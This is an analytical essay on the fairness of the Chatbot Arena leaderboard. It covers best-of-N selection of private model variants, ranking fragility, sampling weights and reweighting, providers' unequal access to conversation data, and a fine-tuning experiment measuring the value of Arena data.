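Whether 5 or 14 points matter depends on how crowded the leaderboard is. In the middle of the vision board in March 2025, the two Aya experiments found four models within 17 points and nine within 38, or about one place for every four points. At that density, choosing the best of 50 identical copies would raise a model three or four places by luck alone. Choosing the best of 27 different variants, which adds 27.6 real points, would raise it about seven places.

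The top of the text leaderboard is at least as crowded. In September 2026, Arena's list of the best models at each price included Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493. These four models from three companies were within 13 points of each other, and models that were not the best for their price may have scored between them. An extra 14 points would have put Gemini 3.8 Flash above the other three, and an extra 5 would have brought Muse Spark 1.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6.

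A user would hardly notice the same 13 points. A model with that lead should win 51.9% of its battles against the other model, about one more in fifty than an equal model would. The luck causes only a small error in the score but a large one in the rank, and companies advertise the rank.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leading model. Trying every combination of deletions would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models. It then removes the most influential votes and recalculates the Bradley-Terry scores. Because of this recalculation, any reported change in rank is certain, but the method can miss cases where deleting a few votes would have changed the ranking.

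In a set of 57,477 Arena votes from the period when GPT-4 led the board, removing two votes moved first place from the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 to the November 2023 preview. In both votes, the November preview had lost to a much weaker model, in one case Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd. (Huang and colleagues reverse the two GPT-4 versions at one point, but the votes they removed make sense only in this order.) Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

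Deleting two votes can move a score only slightly. For a model with 4,000 votes, deleting one such upset adds about 0.2 points, so the two GPT-4 versions must have been within about half a point of each other. The margin of error at 4,000 votes is about 11 points, so they were already effectively tied. The two votes were also chosen from the whole dataset because deleting them had the most effect. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the order.

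Huang and colleagues compared several other datasets. Changing first place took 28 deletions out of 29,845 votes (0.09%) on Arena's vision board, and 92 out of 3,355 (2.7%) on MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is less fragile because of its experts and better questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also includes only six models, and a short list can easily have a clear winner. The professional basketball results they tested aren't crowdsourced, yet changing first place took only 17 deletions out of 109,892 games, so a close race at the top seems to be enough to make a ranking fragile.

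A provider doesn't need much luck for best-of-N selection to change its rank. When half a point separates first place from second, the 1.4 points gained by testing just two different variants and choosing the better one can decide which company ranks first.

### Statistical remedies

The cleanest correction is to choose the variant using pre-release votes and score it using only votes cast afterwards. There is a precedent for this calculation. In July 2026, according to the changelog, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search boards from votes cast on or after 1 July. The entry gives no reason for the date, so Arena may not have been correcting for selection.

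Discarding votes makes a score less precise. A score based on 2,000 fresh votes has a standard error of 7.8 points. If Arena pools them with 3,000 older votes, the score of the best of ten identical copies has a typical error of 7.0 points, counting both noise and bias, so pooling is slightly more accurate. For the best of 50 copies, the typical error of the pooled score is 9.3 points, so using only fresh votes is more accurate. In its reply to the audit, LMArena announced a plan to keep all the votes and, if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived.

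A leaderboard that is meant to be fair should still accept somewhat noisier scores to remove the bias from pooling, because that bias always favours the providers that test the most, while random noise affects all providers equally in the long run. Arena would also have to keep the score from the fresh votes, whatever it is. If a provider could withdraw a disappointing model and release another, it could use the fresh votes to select the best variant again.

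Another approach keeps all the votes and shrinks the winner's score towards the average of the provider's variants, a common statistical method for comparing many noisy measurements. In the example with a spread of 15 points, Arena would multiply the winner's lead over that average by 0.85. This would reduce the lead from 32.5 points to 27.6, removing the 4.9 points expected from luck. If the variants were identical, the factor would be zero and the winner would get the average score.

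Shrinking is efficient, but it would be hard to defend to a provider. Arena would have to estimate the spread for each family, which is feasible with 27 variants but not with two. The method also assumes a bell curve. If one variant is very different from the others and truly 60 points better, a factor of 0.85 wrongly takes 9 points away from it. A company would object if its failed experiments lowered its best model's score, and readers would struggle to see why a model's score depends on models they cannot use.

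Disclosure requires less of Arena. Singh and colleagues want providers to state how many variants they tested and Arena to publish every variant's score permanently. The number of variants alone gives readers only a range for how much luck added to the best score. If a provider tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, luck could have added 14 points if the variants were identical, or 5.5 if their spread was 15 points. With all the scores, a reader could estimate the spread and correct the best score for luck.

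The same researchers propose a limit on private variants, such as three per provider at a time. With three variants and a spread of 15, the expected gain falls to 13.8 points, of which only 2.1 are luck. But a company willing to wait could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. The researchers also propose a cap for each model launch, which would prevent this if Arena could tell where one launch ends and the next begins.

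A similar problem arose years earlier in prediction contests, such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see a score each time. Each score reveals a little about the hidden test answers, which a team can use to climb the leaderboard without improving its method. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed showing a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the team learns almost nothing from small random changes.

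Blum and Hardt proved that if teams make k submissions against a test set of n examples, the Ladder leaderboard's largest error grows at most like (log(k)/n)^(1/3). With Kaggle's method, the error could grow much faster, like √k. When they attacked both systems, Kaggle's scores became unreliable after relatively few submissions, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. On submissions from a real contest, the two leaderboards were nearly the same, so honest teams lost little under the Ladder.

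The Ladder would fit Arena less well because its main purpose is to stop contestants from learning the answers to a fixed test, and Arena's visitors keep asking new questions. It could still limit what a provider learns about voters' tastes from private scores, since the provider would see only improvements larger than a set margin. But the margin must be large to screen out lucky scores. Suppose a provider's first copy gets exactly the right score and the provider then tests 49 more identical copies with 3,000 votes each. With a margin of 12 points, there is a 77% chance that at least one copy will appear to be an improvement. A margin of 20 points cuts the chance to 4%, but then a variant that really is 15 points better will usually go unrecognized.

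The version of the Ladder that tracks each team's best score also assumes that each team has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when a contestant holds several, the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A codename on Arena works much like an extra account, so Arena would have to apply the margin to all of a provider's variants together. It could do this because the codenames hide the provider only from voters.

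## Unequal sampling rates and the reweighting meant to correct them

Arena chooses which two models compete in each battle. Singh and colleagues argue that it has chosen models from a few large companies far more often than models from everyone else. Arena agrees that it shows some models more often, but says that it picks them because they are good or new, and that its statistical methods keep the extra battles from distorting the scores.

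### The highest daily rates

A model's sampling rate is the share of battles in which it appears. Singh and colleagues measured daily rates from battles their script collected in early 2025 and reported the highest daily rate for any single model from each provider. This was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Each figure describes one model on one day, not the provider's total share of Arena's traffic.

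A measure like this can be distorted by chance, because a rate based on a few dozen battles is very imprecise and a provider with many models has many chances of a lucky high count. The daily samples were larger than the collection's average of about 65 battles a day (5,864 over three months), because the script did not run every day. It collected about 150 battles on the days when it ran, and the researchers used only days with at least 100. The record rates in their appendix fall on 30 different days, with an average of 154 battles each.

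| Provider | Model and date (2025) | Battles with the model | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma, private variant, 31 January | 52 of 152 | 34.2% | 27–42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview, 28 February | 34 of 100 | 34.0% | 25–44% |
| xAI | anonymous-test, private variant, 28 February | 22 of 100 | 22.0% | 15–31% |
| Meta | gaia, private variant, 19 March | 27 of 151 | 17.9% | 13–25% |
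| Reka | margherita-plain, private variant, 9 March | 5 of 151 | 3.3% | 1–8% |

Chance inflates these maximums. Suppose every model appears in 5% of battles and someone checks 150 battles on each of 30 days. A provider with one model would record a maximum daily rate of about 9%. For Google, which has 18 models in the appendix, the expected maximum would be about 11%. Small differences between providers therefore mean little, but chance cannot explain a maximum of 34%, even if the true rate were 15%.

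A more serious problem is that the measure mostly reflects private tests and launches. Four of the five records in the table belong to private variants, and the fifth belongs to GPT-4.5 on the day after the date in its name. Among Google's released models, the highest rate was only 10.6%, for Gemma 3 27B, which is lower than the 12.6% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and the 13.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Reka had only one model in the data, so it had little chance of reaching a high maximum.

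Comparing new models on the same day is fairer. On 11 March, three private variants from Cohere, one from Meta, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B each appeared in 7% to 11% of battles, a spread that chance could easily produce. On 28 February, however, GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 battles and xAI's variant in 22, while a new reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in 9 and Google's private variant zizou-10 in 8. On 19 March, Meta's gaia appeared in 27 of 151 battles and OLMo 2 32B in 5. OLMo is an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its name on Arena dates it to that month.

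Arena therefore seems to have treated new models alike on some days and very differently on others. The models treated worse included one of Google's variants, so large companies didn't simply fare better than small ones.

The gap is smaller when averaged over a longer period. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary models filled 61.4% of the places in battles between January 2024 and April 2025, and open-weight and open-source models filled the other 38.6%. The proprietary group had 119 models and the open group had 124, so a proprietary model had about 1.7 times as many battles on average. Part of that difference comes from how long Arena kept each model on the site. LMArena has written that over 40% of battles include an open model, but if each of those battles paired one open model with one proprietary model, open models would fill only about 20% of the places.

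### The published weights

Arena controls these rates with sampling weights, numbers that raise or lower a model's chance of appearing. Under a leaderboard policy last updated on 27 May (LMArena, 2025), a new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes. The ten models with the highest Arena scores had a weight of 3, and other released models had a weight of 1.

A hypothetical pool of 60 models has 5 new models, the top ten and 45 others. If each new model has a weight of 5, each top-ten model 3 and each other model 1, the weights add up to 25 + 30 + 45 = 100, so each unit of weight gives a 1% chance of filling a given place. With two places per battle, a new model appears in about 10% of battles, a top-ten model in 6% and any other model in 2%. A provider with four of the top ten has a combined weight of 12. The chance that both places go to other providers is about 0.88 × 0.88,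 or 77%, so this provider appears in about 23% of battles.

Under this rule, the model in tenth place gets three times as many battles as the model in eleventh, even if only a point separates them. A provider could therefore triple its model's exposure by publishing the luckiest of several variants, if the few points gained lift it into the top ten. The extra votes would then tend to correct the lucky score, and the model might drop out of the top ten, but it would still have appeared in the additional battles.

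Being new can raise a model's sampling weight even more than ranking highly. Singh and colleagues point out that private variants count as new models and also receive high weights. If three of the five new models in the example belong to the provider with four top-ten models, that provider's combined weight rises from 12 to 27 and its models appear in about 47% of battles.

The 27 May policy was a revision, and earlier versions may have had different numbers. Singh and colleagues date one version to December 2024 and note that Arena already gave extra weight to new models and the top ten. If the 27 May weights also applied while the audit collected its data, they fit the rates of 7% to 11% on 11 March well but cannot explain a rate of 34%. In the imagined pool, a model would need a weight of about 22 to appear that often. Even if the site had hosted only the top ten and one newcomer, a weight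 of 5 would have put the newcomer in about 28% of battles. Arena either used other weights at the time or made exceptions for particular models.

The same policy guaranteed a weight of 1 to the best model from each of the ten leading providers, "to ensure diversity of battles". Some released models probably had lower weights, since the guarantee would otherwise have been unnecessary.

Arena favours the top ten mainly to give its visitors a better experience. In its reply to the audit, LMArena wrote that it shows the best models more often "regardless of provider". Arena has also explained that extra battles for new models help their scores settle quickly. Singh and colleagues repeated their finding about sampling rates at NeurIPS later in 2025.

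Arena has a sensible reason to show top models more often. Visitors use the site for free and supply all the votes, and many come to try the best models. If Arena drew from the hypothetical pool of 60 models with equal probability, only 31% of battles would include a top-ten model. The weights raise this to 52%. A site that mostly showed mediocre models might lose visitors, and with fewer votes every score would be less precise. But Arena can serve its visitors well without hiding the weights or changing them for particular launches.

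Arena's public description has become less specific since then. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) no longer gave numbers, describing the chance of drawing a released model only as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as worded by October, keeps "typically uniform" and mentions adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience, but omits the example of new and leading models. Arena may have stopped favouring them, or only stopped mentioning it. Outsiders can no longer calculate the rule's effect on a given provider, as they could in May 2025.

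The 2026 versions do limit the exposure of unreleased models. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two of them. These limits are loose, since unreleased models could still appear in up to 80% of battles and fill up to 40% of the places across all battles.

### What extra battles do to a score

As long as the Bradley-Terry model holds, extra battles narrow a language model's margin of error but do not raise its expected score. LMArena published its ranking software with an example that fits scores to 140,000 released battles. In that example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a margin of 6.5 points, while Grok 4, which had just joined the leaderboard, has a margin of 14.9. The difference implies that Gemini had about five times as many votes as Grok.

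Extra battles can move a score if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, A beats C 40% of the time, and B and C are even. No set of strengths fits all three results, because if B and C were equally strong, A would beat them equally often. This could happen if, for example, B and C were equally good overall but C answered better on the kinds of questions where A was weak.

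With 100 battles for each pair, A wins 70 + 40 = 110, C wins 60 + 50 = 110, and B wins 30 + 50 = 80. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models by total wins, so A and C tie and B is about 70 points behind them.

Now suppose Arena shows A against B nine times as often, in 900 battles, and leaves the other two pairs at 100 each. A still beats B 70% of the time and loses to C as often as before, but its score is now about 31 points above C's. The 900 battles between A and B count for more in the fit, which widens the gap between their scores. C did no better than even against B, so its score falls below A's as well. A 31-point lead implies that A wins 54% of its battles against C, but it actually wins 40%.

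These percentages are invented, and real models are probably less inconsistent. But Arena's weights do change the mix of opponents. In the pool of 60, a top-ten model meets another top-ten model in 28% of its battles under the May 2025 weights, compared with 15% if Arena drew every model equally often. This helps a model that does unusually well against strong opponents and hurts one that wins mainly by beating weak ones. There is no general reason why it should help Google more than Reka, so uneven sampling could distort the scores without favouring the companies that appear most.

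### How reweighting restores the tie

Arena corrects for this by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often its two models meet. In the example, each battle between A and B would count one ninth as much as a battle between A and C. The 900 battles between A and B would then have the same total influence as the 100 between A and C, and A and C would tie again.

Chiang and colleagues had described the method in 2024. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives each vote a penalty, which is large when the formula considered the actual result unlikely, and it looks for the strengths with the smallest total penalty. The reweighted fit first divides each penalty by the probability of drawing that pair:

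total penalty = sum over all battles of (penalty for the result) / P(pair)

If Arena draws one pair nine times as often as another, dividing by P(pair) gives each of its comparisons one-ninth the weight. The estimated strengths are then the ones that would fit best if every pair met equally often.

It is unclear how much the live leaderboard used this method at first. Arena announced an "improved reweighting scheme" in its changelog for 23 July 2025, which suggests that an earlier one existed. But when it later released Arena-Rank, the open-source software that calculates its leaderboards, it listed reweighting among the upgrades of the previous few months. If the scores in the audit's period had no reweighting, or only a weaker form, they were more exposed to uneven sampling than the founding paper implied.

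The correction makes scores less certain. If each of the 1,100 battles in the example is roughly a coin toss, the gap between A and B has a standard error of about 11 points without reweighting. Reweighting raises it to about 18, because it shifts influence from the 900 battles that measure this gap directly to the 200 that do not. If Arena had split the 1,100 battles evenly among the three pairs, the standard error would have been about 15 points.

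The estimate of the gap between A and C, which decides first place, loses more precision. Its standard error is about 26 points after reweighting, compared with 15 under an even split. Reweighting can remove the distortion caused by an uneven schedule, but it can't recover the votes A and C would have received under an even one.

LMArena acknowledged this drawback in July 2025. It told readers to expect wider confidence intervals and more ties, especially on boards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images. These ties have been easier to overlook since LMArena began listing models by raw rank, because a model in second place is listed second however wide its interval is.

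### Whether scores stay unbiased

Arena now claims that, with this reweighting, its scores "remain unbiased" no matter how it sets the sampling probabilities. This is true only under certain conditions, and Arena's own rules violate some of them.

Chiang and colleagues require each pair's probability of meeting to stay above a fixed positive number, because the method divides by it. Suppose that A and C never meet. Their relative scores then depend only on their results against B, and A finishes 147 points ahead of C, although C would win 60% of their battles. Reweighting can't correct this, because there are no battles between A and C to count more heavily. Retired models can never meet the ones that arrive on Arena later, so many pairs have a probability of zero. Two private variants can't meet either, because every battle must include a released model.

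A pair that rarely meets causes a milder form of the same problem. If two models have met five times, those five votes carry as much total weight as 5,000 votes between two popular models. The result is unbiased but very noisy, unless Arena limits the weights.

Chiang and colleagues also require the sampling probabilities to stabilize over time. Arena's probabilities change whenever a model joins the site, reaches 3,000 votes or enters the top ten. The method can accommodate these changes if Arena uses the probability that applied at the time of each battle, but a simple count of how often each pair has met combines periods with different probabilities. Even when the conditions hold, only the estimated win rates are exactly unbiased. Bradley-Terry scores, which require a more complicated calculation from the same votes, lose their bias only as votes accumulate.

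The mix of users and questions must also be the same for every pair. By May 2025, Arena had collected about 3 million votes in two years, or about 4,000 a day. At that rate, a model in 34% of battles would reach 3,000 votes in just over two days, while a model in 2% of battles would need more than five weeks. The first model's score would reflect whatever people asked on those two days, perhaps including many questions from visitors who came to try it. Reweighting by pair does not correct this, because it changes how much each pair counts, not who voted or what they asked.

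If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, a language model has no single true strength for an "unbiased" score to match. Arena instead aims for the score a language model would have if every pair on the site were compared equally often. That target is reasonable, but it depends on which models are on the site.

In the same three-model example, suppose that B's provider adds an identical copy of B and every pair then meets equally often. A beats each copy of B 70% of the time, and C is even with each. A then leads C by about 36 points, slightly more than the 31 points that came from showing A against B nine times as often. Reweighting would change nothing, because the pairs are already sampled equally. Treating pairs equally gives the most influence to the most numerous kinds of model, so a provider with many similar models on the site can affect the ranking even if Arena never favours it.

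A provider would find this hard to exploit. In the example, the copy of B helps A, which may belong to a competitor. A provider could gain by adding copies of a model that its own leading model beats unusually often, but it would have to identify that model, and the copies would have to meet Arena's listing rules. The effect disappears if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

Even perfect reweighting would not address two of the audit's complaints. It does not remove the luck in best-of-N selection, because that luck is in the votes themselves. It also does not change how many conversations a model's provider may be able to use. If Arena counts each of the model's battles as one ninth of a battle, the model has still answered every prompt.

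Outsiders can check some of this. Arena-Rank is free to download and modify, so anyone can run it on made-up battles and see whether it restores the tie between A and C. To check the published scores, they would also need the votes. In May 2025, LMArena promised that from July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. By April 2026, Arena promised only "a fraction of the data". With only some of the votes, a researcher can test the method but can't confirm that a particular model's score is right.

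### Sampling the uncertain pairs

Arena could also avoid much of the imbalance by choosing battles differently. Chiang and colleagues proposed a rule, known as active sampling, that sends votes where they reduce uncertainty the most. If a pair has met n times, and V is the estimated variance of its results, then the chance of drawing that pair next is proportional to

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

The sampling rule picks each pair of models with probability proportional to the pair's current standard error minus what that error would be after one more battle. This difference shrinks quickly as battles accumulate. If two pairs have the same variance, one that has met 100 times is about 27 times as likely to come up next as one that has met 900 times. Pairs with unpredictable results also get more battles than pairs whose results vary little. The rule does not use a model's rank or provider.

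Chiang and colleagues wrote as though Arena had already used this rule, and reported that it needed fewer votes than random sampling for the same precision, sometimes far fewer. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using it in 2025, and urged Arena to adopt it and report regularly on how it did so. Reweighting would also lose less precision under a rule that concentrates votes on pairs with little data, since fewer pairs would have only a handful of battles.

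But active sampling would not give every provider the same exposure, because new models have the most uncertain scores. The right-hand column of this table gives a rough estimate of how active sampling would change exposure in the imagined pool of 60. It removes the bonus for the top ten and keeps the weight of 5 for new models.

| A provider's models in the pool | Share of battles with the weights of May 2025 | Share without the top-ten bonus |
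|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 2% | 2.5% |
| Four in the top ten | 23% | 10% |
| Four in the top ten and three new ones | 47% | 42% |

The change would cut exposure by more than half for a provider that only has strong released models, but would make little difference for one that keeps testing new variants. Singh and colleagues' proposed limit on private variants would therefore do more to even out exposure than active sampling, at least for the providers that test the most. Without the top-ten bonus, the provider in the last row would appear in about 21% of battles if it had one new variant instead of three.

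Active sampling would also be worse for visitors. A strong model with 50,000 votes has little uncertainty in its rating, so the rule would rarely show it, except against a newcomer. Someone who came to try the best models would often get two obscure ones. Arena could compromise by reserving, say, half of all battles for popular models and using the active rule for the rest. It would know the probability of sampling each pair and could use that in the reweighting.

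In spring 2025, The Decoder reported that Arena was considering fairer ways to choose which models to show. The policy in use by October 2026 does not mention active sampling.

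## Who receives the conversations, and what training on them is worth

Every battle produces a conversation as well as a vote. The suspected loop depends on providers collecting these conversations and training on them to raise their next model's score. Singh and colleagues have good evidence that a few large companies collect far more of them than anyone else. Their evidence on how much the conversations help is weaker, especially for companies that already have many users of their own.

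### What a provider gets from a battle

When a visitor asks a question, Arena forwards it to whoever runs each of the two models. OpenAI runs its own models, so it receives every prompt that Arena sends to them. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* warns that outside AI providers "may access and use" personal information that visitors share. The provider also has its own model's answer, but not the rival's answer or the vote, which stay with Arena. It does see any follow-up question, which may hint at whether the first answer was any good.

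Providers had to request the votes. According to Singh and colleagues, a provider could ask for 20% of the data from its own models' battles, including the prompts and votes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as revised in 2025, offered such data to providers "who wish to improve their models", with users' personal details removed and sometimes without the opposing model's name. Arena therefore expected providers to train on its data and regarded sharing it as a service to them.

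Open-weight models often run on another company's servers, so that company receives the prompts, and the developer has to rely on the 20% sample and whatever Arena releases to the public. If a model appears in 10,000 battles, a developer that serves it gets all 10,000 prompts and can request the votes for 2,000 of them, while a developer that relies on a host gets only the sample of 2,000. Open-weight developers can avoid this disadvantage by serving their own models. Cohere, for example, publishes the weights of its Aya models but served them to Arena itself, so it received all their prompts.

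Cohere logged far more data on its own servers than Arena supplied on request. Arena's sample contained 43,729 battles from March 2024 to March 2025, while Cohere's log contained 567,319 entries from Arena, 13 times as many. The comparison is rough because the log includes follow-up questions, empty records and presumably conversations in which nobody voted. Arena's sample also includes the votes, which the log lacks.

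Anyone can use the public releases, but they contain less and are older. About 90% of the public battles in the audit's historical collection list the two models, the winner and a few labels, without the conversation. In July 2025, Arena released a large set of full conversations with 135,634 votes, the last from 24 July. LMArena (2025) reported that about a third of recent prompts were "hard" and that this share had grown substantially. In September 2026, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still described the July 2025 set as the latest public release, so an outsider relying on it was working with questions at least a year old.

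A provider receives more prompts by testing private variants, whether or not it releases them. When Singh and colleagues went from one Cohere variant to three, Cohere's share of prompts (presumably its share of Arena's battles) rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The share slightly more than tripled, as expected if Arena gives each new model its own boost. A provider that tests 27 variants until each has 3,000 votes receives at least 81,000 conversations, nearly twice as many as in the sample Cohere got for a whole year.

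### The estimated shares

Nobody outside Arena has seen a record of what each provider received. Singh and colleagues estimated these amounts from the number of battles the leaderboard listed for each model. Arena had about 3 million votes by then, and each battle involves two models, so they assumed 6 million model calls in total. The table's last column divides these calls among the models in each group.

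| Group | Models | Estimated share of calls | Average calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 31,000 |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 21,500 |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 13,000 |

By this estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of the calls and Google 19.2%, or roughly 1.2 million each. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which is 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Most of that difference comes from how many models each group entered and how good they were. The average proprietary model received 1.4 times as many calls as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as many as the average open-source model.

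The audit's abstract presents these figures as shares of all Arena data, which understates how many conversations the largest providers saw, because each prompt goes to two models. If OpenAI's models fill 20.4% of the places in battles and Arena draws opponents without regard to provider, OpenAI receives about 37% of all battle prompts. By the same calculation, Google receives about 35%. The leaderboard's counts also leave out private variants, so the true figures for the heaviest testers are probably higher.

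The shares for open models, by contrast, can overstate how much data their developers received. They measure how often a model answered a question, but Arena gave developers at most a fifth of those conversations when the model ran on someone else's servers.

### "8.8%" and "40.9%"

Arena and its critics published very different figures for open models. The audit's text says that 41 fully open-source models received 8.8% of the data, but its table gives 8.9%, which makes the three groups add up to 100%. LMArena replied that the official figure for open models was 40.9% and that the audit's calculation had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

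The two figures cover different groups. The 8.8% includes only models under licences that the audit classed as open-source, such as MIT and Apache 2.0. Llama and Gemma have more restrictive licences and belong to the open-weight group, which received another 29.7%. Together the two groups received 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. Singh and colleagues counted the open-weight models, but anyone who saw only the 8.8% could easily have thought Arena gave all open models less than a tenth of its traffic.

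It is less clear what the 40.9% measures. Arena described it in a birthday post as "nearly 41% of battles involving an open model", and LMArena has used similar wording elsewhere. Read literally, this would put open models in only a fifth of the places, or slightly more. If open models filled 38.6% of the places, about 62% of battles would include at least one. The simplest explanation is that LMArena calculated the share of places and described it loosely. In that case the two figures roughly agree, and the remaining two-point difference could come from the different periods they cover.

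Singh and colleagues, on the other side, make a similar slip. Their summary on Cohere's website gives 62.8% as the share of proprietary providers, but in the paper that is the share of the four largest companies, including Meta, whose models on the public board were open-weight. Licences are a poor guide to who benefits in any case, because Google gains data from its open-weight Gemma models as well as from Gemini.

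### Why last month's questions help with next month's

Many of the questions that Arena's visitors ask repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere had received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Including close paraphrases, identified with software that measures similarity of meaning, raised the figure to 9%.

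Cohere could spot a repeat only if both copies went to one of its models. A provider with five times as much traffic would have more old prompts to match against new ones, so it would probably recognize a larger share of the new ones.

LMArena had studied the same question in *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, using 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day, which leaves about 25% with an earlier match, compared with 9% in the audit. The two results are compatible because LMArena used a looser definition of similarity (a threshold of 0.7, where the audit required 0.95, though with different software) and compared each prompt with every earlier day instead of a single month.

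LMArena also looked at which prompts people repeat, and found that about 2.1% of all prompts were some form of "hi". Other repeats were favourite trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which became more common when a new model came out. Many repeats came from one person putting the same question to several pairs of models on the same day. These same-day repeats help explain why the audit found more duplication within a month than between months, and they give a provider little help with future questions.

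Memorizing repeated prompts therefore helps a model's ranking only a little. If 9% of next month's prompts were repeats, and training on them raised a model's win rate on those prompts from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate would rise by 1.8 percentage points, which is about 12 points of Arena score. The real gain would be smaller, because Arena removes duplicates such as greetings before it calculates the rankings, and because prompts like "hi" leave little room for a better answer.

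The larger benefit probably comes from learning what kinds of questions visitors ask. Arena's questions are unusual in some ways. Singh and colleagues cite a check of 33,000 released conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer. The mix also changes quickly. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a provider that noticed early could have added more Russian to its training data. Singh and colleagues point out that a provider can use Arena data this way, or to generate similar artificial examples, without training on the real conversations.

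This use doesn't require much data, however. A random sample of 10,000 prompts is enough to estimate the share of any language or topic to within about one percentage point, so Cohere could learn the current mix almost as well as OpenAI could. Only providers limited to the old public releases lose out, and a small fresh sample would fix most of their problem.

### The fine-tuning experiment

To find out what training on the conversations is worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Cohere model three times. Fine-tuning is further training on example conversations, which teaches a model to answer in the same way. Each run started from the same base model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and only the mixture of examples changed. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mixture. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction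 following, mathematics, code and several languages. Each run used about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128.

The three models then answered the 500 questions in Arena-Hard, a test that Arena's researchers had assembled from difficult English prompts written by visitors. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked the better one. The three models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The table converts the win rates into points using the formula for Arena scores.

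| Arena share of the mixture | Approximate Arena examples | Win rate against Llama | Equivalent lead over Llama | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 116,000 | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 42.7% is too large to be due to chance, because with 500 questions each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Singh and colleagues did little to optimize the training, and they suggest that a company with more data and patience would do better.

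The first 50,000 Arena examples added about 154 points, and the next 66,000 added only about 50. If that pattern continued, a provider with ten times as much data as a smaller rival would gain more, but far less than ten times as much.

The total number of examples was fixed, so each Arena conversation replaced an example from Cohere's collection. The experiment measured how much more useful Arena data was than that collection. The collection may have had too little ordinary chat, in which case chat from another source might have helped nearly as much. A fourth model, trained on conversations from an unrelated chatbot, would have shown how much of the gain was specific to Arena.

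The answers in the Arena examples also matter. Singh and colleagues describe the examples only as samples from Arena battles, and many models in those battles were much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. A small model trained to imitate their answers may improve because the answers are good, regardless of who wrote the prompts. A provider that only receives prompts through its own servers doesn't get its rivals' answers and would have to write or generate good ones itself.

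The MMLU scores don't support a conclusion as strong as Singh and colleagues' claim that the gains were "highly specific" to Arena. MMLU mostly tests factual knowledge, which a model acquires long before fine-tuning, so even excellent training in conversation might not change the score. The 70% model scored only 0.6 points below the one with no Arena data, and the 30% model did worse than both, so more Arena data did not steadily lower the score. The results show that training on Arena conversations didn't make the model more knowledgeable, but they don't show whether people elsewhere would also have preferred the new answers. A test with chat questions from a different group of users would have been more informative.

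### The 112% figure

The audit's most quoted number, a 112.3% relative gain in win rate, comes from this experiment, where the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A relative gain depends heavily on the starting point. If the first model had won 45% of its comparisons, the same improvement of 204 rating points would have taken it to about 73%, a relative gain of 61%. The rise of 26 percentage points is easier to interpret, and it brought the model from well behind a small Llama to level with it.

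LMArena objected to the claim that a provider could gain 112% "in Chatbot Arena". The gain was measured on Arena-Hard, which LMArena pointed out is a fixed set of 500 questions with a machine judge and no human votes. That is true, and the experiment did not measure any model's Arena score. But Arena's own researchers published Arena-Hard, and Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. Such a high correlation makes it a sensible first choice for anyone who can't run the experiment on the site itself.

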